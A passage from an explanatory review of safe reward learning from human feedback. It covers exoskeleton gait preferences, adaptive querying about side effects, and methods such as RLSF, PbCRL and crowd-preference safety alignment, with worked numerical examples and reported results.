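ROIAL treats all of a wearer's labels as evidence about one fixed reward function. But a new wearer may find a long step frightening in the first session and comfortable in the fifth, and a recovering patient may tolerate more each week. The region excluded because of earlier labels is then too large. If the wearer gets tired, it may become too small within an hour.

There is little direct evidence of how quickly this happens. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) studied on-screen feedback for people doing mental tasks. A progress bar put them under time pressure, though nothing happened if it filled up. One pilot participant said that the bar hardly distracted her at first but made her more anxious once she was tired. This single comment shows only that such a change can happen.

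A designer could allow for change by making the model less certain about old answers. Suppose the program adds 0.02 to the variance of each untried gait after every session. The wrongly excluded gait's variance rises from 0.25 to 0.45 after ten sessions. At λ = 0.45, its score is then just above 0, so the wearer can try it again.

With a negative λ, the same adjustment has the opposite effect. At λ = −0.45, the excluded gait never returns, and an approved gait with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 drops out after ten sessions unless the wearer tries it in the meantime. This would suit a patient who may have become more sensitive, but it could eventually leave a cautious program with nothing to propose.

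The boundary also differs between people, so one that is right for one wearer can be wrong for the next from the first trial.

### The case for asking about danger

Some researchers direct questions to the places where a system's estimates of harm are wrong. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, consider robots that can do their task but lack information about its side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. The robot initially treats every action as safe and learns penalties from people's feedback.

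The program first groups situations with similar features, such as those with a vase on a carpet. It asks about a few from each group and compares the answers with its predictions. The larger its error for a group, the more of the next questions it asks about that group. If the errors in three groups are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it splits ten questions into one, three and six. Every group gets at least one question, however small its error.

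The program also chooses how to ask. A person might approve or reject an action, rate how severe its effects are, correct the robot as it moves, pick the safer of two actions or demonstrate a safe one. The program favours formats that people are likely to answer, that take little effort and that have left few errors in its predictions, with a bonus for formats it has rarely used. A classifier then uses the answers to assign new situations a penalty of 0, 5 or 10.

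In four simulated tasks, this method caused about as many side effects as the alternatives, which included a version that picked situations at random, or fewer. Corrections worked with the least feedback but needed constant supervision. Avoiding side effects sometimes made the task much slower. In the vase task, the average cost of reaching the goal was 63, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 54 for one that knew the true penalties.

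The feedback was simulated, except in an Atari game about crossing a road, where the researchers used recordings of human play and eye movements. They assumed that all feedback was accurate and left user studies to future work. The method also didn't limit exposure, because it counts only the time and mental effort each question takes. A designer could make it count distress too, so that the program would favour less distressing types of question. For instance, the program can ask someone to approve a described action without having to carry it out.

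Merker and colleagues describe a related problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may pay little attention to how close it gets to a bystander. The robot may then draw a false conclusion about that distance from accidental patterns in the demonstrations, when it should be uncertain. Their program keeps its estimates for features the person taught well and discards its estimates for neglected ones. It also assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have almost no effect. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the neglected features, so the most informative questions are about them. Each question comes with a note that lists the features to focus on.

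In simulation, this did up to 30.8% better than the standard method with few questions. In the user study, which also used simulated movements, the corrected starting estimate and the notes each significantly improved what the program learned, and they worked better together.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes RLSF, a method that chooses questions by novelty because a model is prone to errors in states it has not encountered. RLSF shows an evaluator a whole trajectory if it contains enough new states, and asks whether each segment is safe. If a segment contains one unsafe moment, every state in it gets the label "unsafe". RLSF then classifies a state as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. If a harmless stretch of road appears in ten segments, and six of them end in a crash, RLSF classifies that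 stretch as unsafe.

Shorter segments reduce these false alarms but take more work to label. Under the theory, the only errors are false alarms, so a policy that is safe by the learned standard is also safe by the true one. But the proof assumes that the evaluator has given feedback on every state, so the guarantee doesn't hold where nobody was asked.

### Working around the gaps

If asking is too harmful, designers can forbid the finished system from using behaviour that nobody has approved. A softer version ranks behaviours by a pessimistic estimate, such as the mean minus two standard deviations. In the example with 200 untested gaits, the highest estimate among them would typically be about 3.1, for a pessimistic score of 0.1. If the standard deviation for the tested gait is 0.2, its score is 1.6, and the system chooses it. This works only if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate.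 The linear model that recommended a gap of zero might have a small standard deviation there, so a firm limit at 5 metres would be safer. Either way, the wearer also loses any good behaviour in the forbidden region.

Rechecking "very bad" labels can recover some of the gaits that were excluded by mistake. The easiest check is to ask "did you mean very bad?" straight after the label, which catches a slip of the finger without another trial. Repeating the gait catches more mistakes. A wearer who would mislabel it 12% of the time would do so twice in a row only about 1.4% of the time, if the two mistakes are independent. But when the first label was right, the wearer has to go through the same bad gait again. It therefore makes sense to repeat mainly gaits just below the threshold whose neighbours have since received good labels, and only if the wearer agrees.

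Occasional random checks would also show how much a program is missing. *Proactive Service Agents* points out that judging an alternative policy from old records requires knowing the probability of each choice the system made. If a program retries excluded gaits 5% of the time, analysts can count each resulting answer 20 times to estimate what it would have learned by always asking. If it never retries them, no weighting can make up for the missing answers. The paper also limits exploration to cases where ethics and safety permit it. A program should never randomly try a stimulator setting that might start a seizure.

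Designers can also borrow labels from other people. The three ROIAL wearers all disliked gaits with very little pelvis roll or pitch but disagreed about steps, so their labels would be more useful for predicting a fourth wearer's preferences about roll and pitch than about steps. Borrowed labels can also wrongly exclude gaits for an unusual wearer, who is then never asked about them and can't correct the error. They are therefore better used as a starting estimate that the wearer's own answers can quickly outweigh.

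Labels from simulation are easier to collect. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people compared simulated robot routes drawn as arrows, answering six questions per task, which exposed nobody to a moving robot. But the researchers wanted a known reward to check the results against, so they told participants that crossing grass might use more energy, and the answers partly reflect that instruction. Labels of this kind would be even less informative about comfort, because researchers can't tell people in advance how comfortable a route will feel.

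### Learning the constraint separately

A program can also learn what is safe separately from what is good, so that a high reward can't make up for danger. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) do this with a method called PbCRL. It learns to score how unsafe each trajectory is from comparisons of which trajectory is safer and a safe or unsafe label for each, and it trains the agent to keep its average score below a limit.

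A model can rank trajectories correctly and still misjudge whether their average cost is within a limit. Suppose nine drives each have a cost of 2 and a tenth, with a series of collisions, has a cost of 60. The average is 7.8, which exceeds a limit of 5. A model that gives the tenth drive a cost of 20 still ranks it last, but the average it calculates is only 3.8, so the agent appears safe. The researchers argue that standard preference models make this mistake because they underestimate rare, very high costs.

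PbCRL pushes the costs of unsafe trajectories further up. On the learned scale, anything above 0 is unsafe. For a trajectory that a respondent has labelled unsafe, the standard method minimises

−log g(cost)

where g is the logistic function. PbCRL instead minimises

−log g(cost − δ)

The gap δ, called the dead zone, was 1 in initial training. At a learned cost of 1, the upward push on the estimate is 0.27 under the standard method and 0.5 with the dead zone. PbCRL also trains the model to spread out its cost estimates, and later adjusts δ so that the model predicts the same share of trajectories to be unsafe as respondents label unsafe.

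The table shows three simulated tasks in which a robot had to reach a place, push a box or press a button, with a cost of 1 per collision. Each cell gives the true average cost, with task performance in brackets.

| Task | Limit | PbCRL | Standard preference model | RLSF | True costs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a place | 20 | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) | 20.7 (23.5) |
| Push a box | 35 | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) | 36.2 (4.8) |
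| Press a button | 40 | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) | 38.3 (9.0) |

In all three tasks, the standard model roughly met the limit it had learned but broke the true one. A test of its labels would not have revealed this, because in the button task it classified 82% of trajectories correctly, slightly more than PbCRL's 80%. By contrast, RLSF was so cautious that it achieved little.

Asking again about the agent's new behaviour helped. Of the 20,000 queries, 18,000 came before the agent's training and 2,000 during it. Without the later queries, the average cost was 22.7 in the first task and 37.5 in the second, both over the limit. The difference in the second task is small compared with the variation between runs, but the difference in the first is reasonable evidence that earlier labels don't fully cover a new agent's behaviour.

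The result also depends on the choice of δ. In the first task, a value of 0.1 left the cost at 27.5, while a value of 2 reduced it to 16.5 but made the agent perform slightly worse. The researchers could compare these values with the true costs, but nobody would have true costs for a real respondent's sense of safety.

A program that knew the true costs supplied all the answers in the robot and driving tests. Only a preliminary language-model test used human labels, which came from an existing dataset. In that test, an AI judge gave PbCRL a win rate of 82.1% for harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for an earlier safety method. Li, Ruan and Geng assume that the labels contain no mistakes, and don't describe any limit on what respondents would see. At ten seconds per query, 20,000 queries would take a person about 56 hours.

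### What a crowd agrees on

People with different goals may still agree on what is dangerous. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to learn that agreement from ordinary preferences, without safety labels. In their model, each person's reward is a personal part plus a shared penalty of K for every unsafe step. If K is large enough, everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. For example, with ten steps and a personal reward between −1 and 1 per step, K must exceed 20.

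A single reward model trained on enough of these preferences will also rank safe trajectories first, but it will learn the majority's other preferences too. If most respondents want a robot to move slowly, adding the learned reward to a new task that calls for speed will slow the robot down. A designer who gives the learned reward less weight to avoid this also weakens the safety penalty.

Lin and Brown therefore use the preferences to learn a set of skills, each matching the behaviour that some respondents prefer. For a new task, a second program chooses among these skills using only the task reward. Because it can act only through the skills, it should stay close to behaviour that people have approved. This is a version of forbidding the region where nobody was asked at deployment, but it still allows new combinations of familiar behaviour.

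Two versions of the new method were tested in six simulated environments. On average, they reduced safety violations to 3% and 2% of the level for an agent that considered only the task, and they achieved 93% and 92% of the task performance of a method that knew the safety rule. In the worst case, one version's violations in one environment were 17% of the task-only level. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the new method's average results changed by less than 0.02 on the normalised scales, while the results of adding the rewards together changed by at least 0.1.

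Mistaken preferences made the agent less safe but hardly affected its task performance. A company that checked only task performance could easily miss the drop in safety.

Simulated users supplied all the preferences, and the method did not limit how much unsafe behaviour they saw. Some of the trajectories they compared came from agents trained to ignore safety, so real respondents would have had to judge a lot of it. The method also requires people to agree on what is dangerous. Agreement is plausible for collisions, but much less so for an exoskeleton gait that one wearer enjoys and another never wants to repeat.
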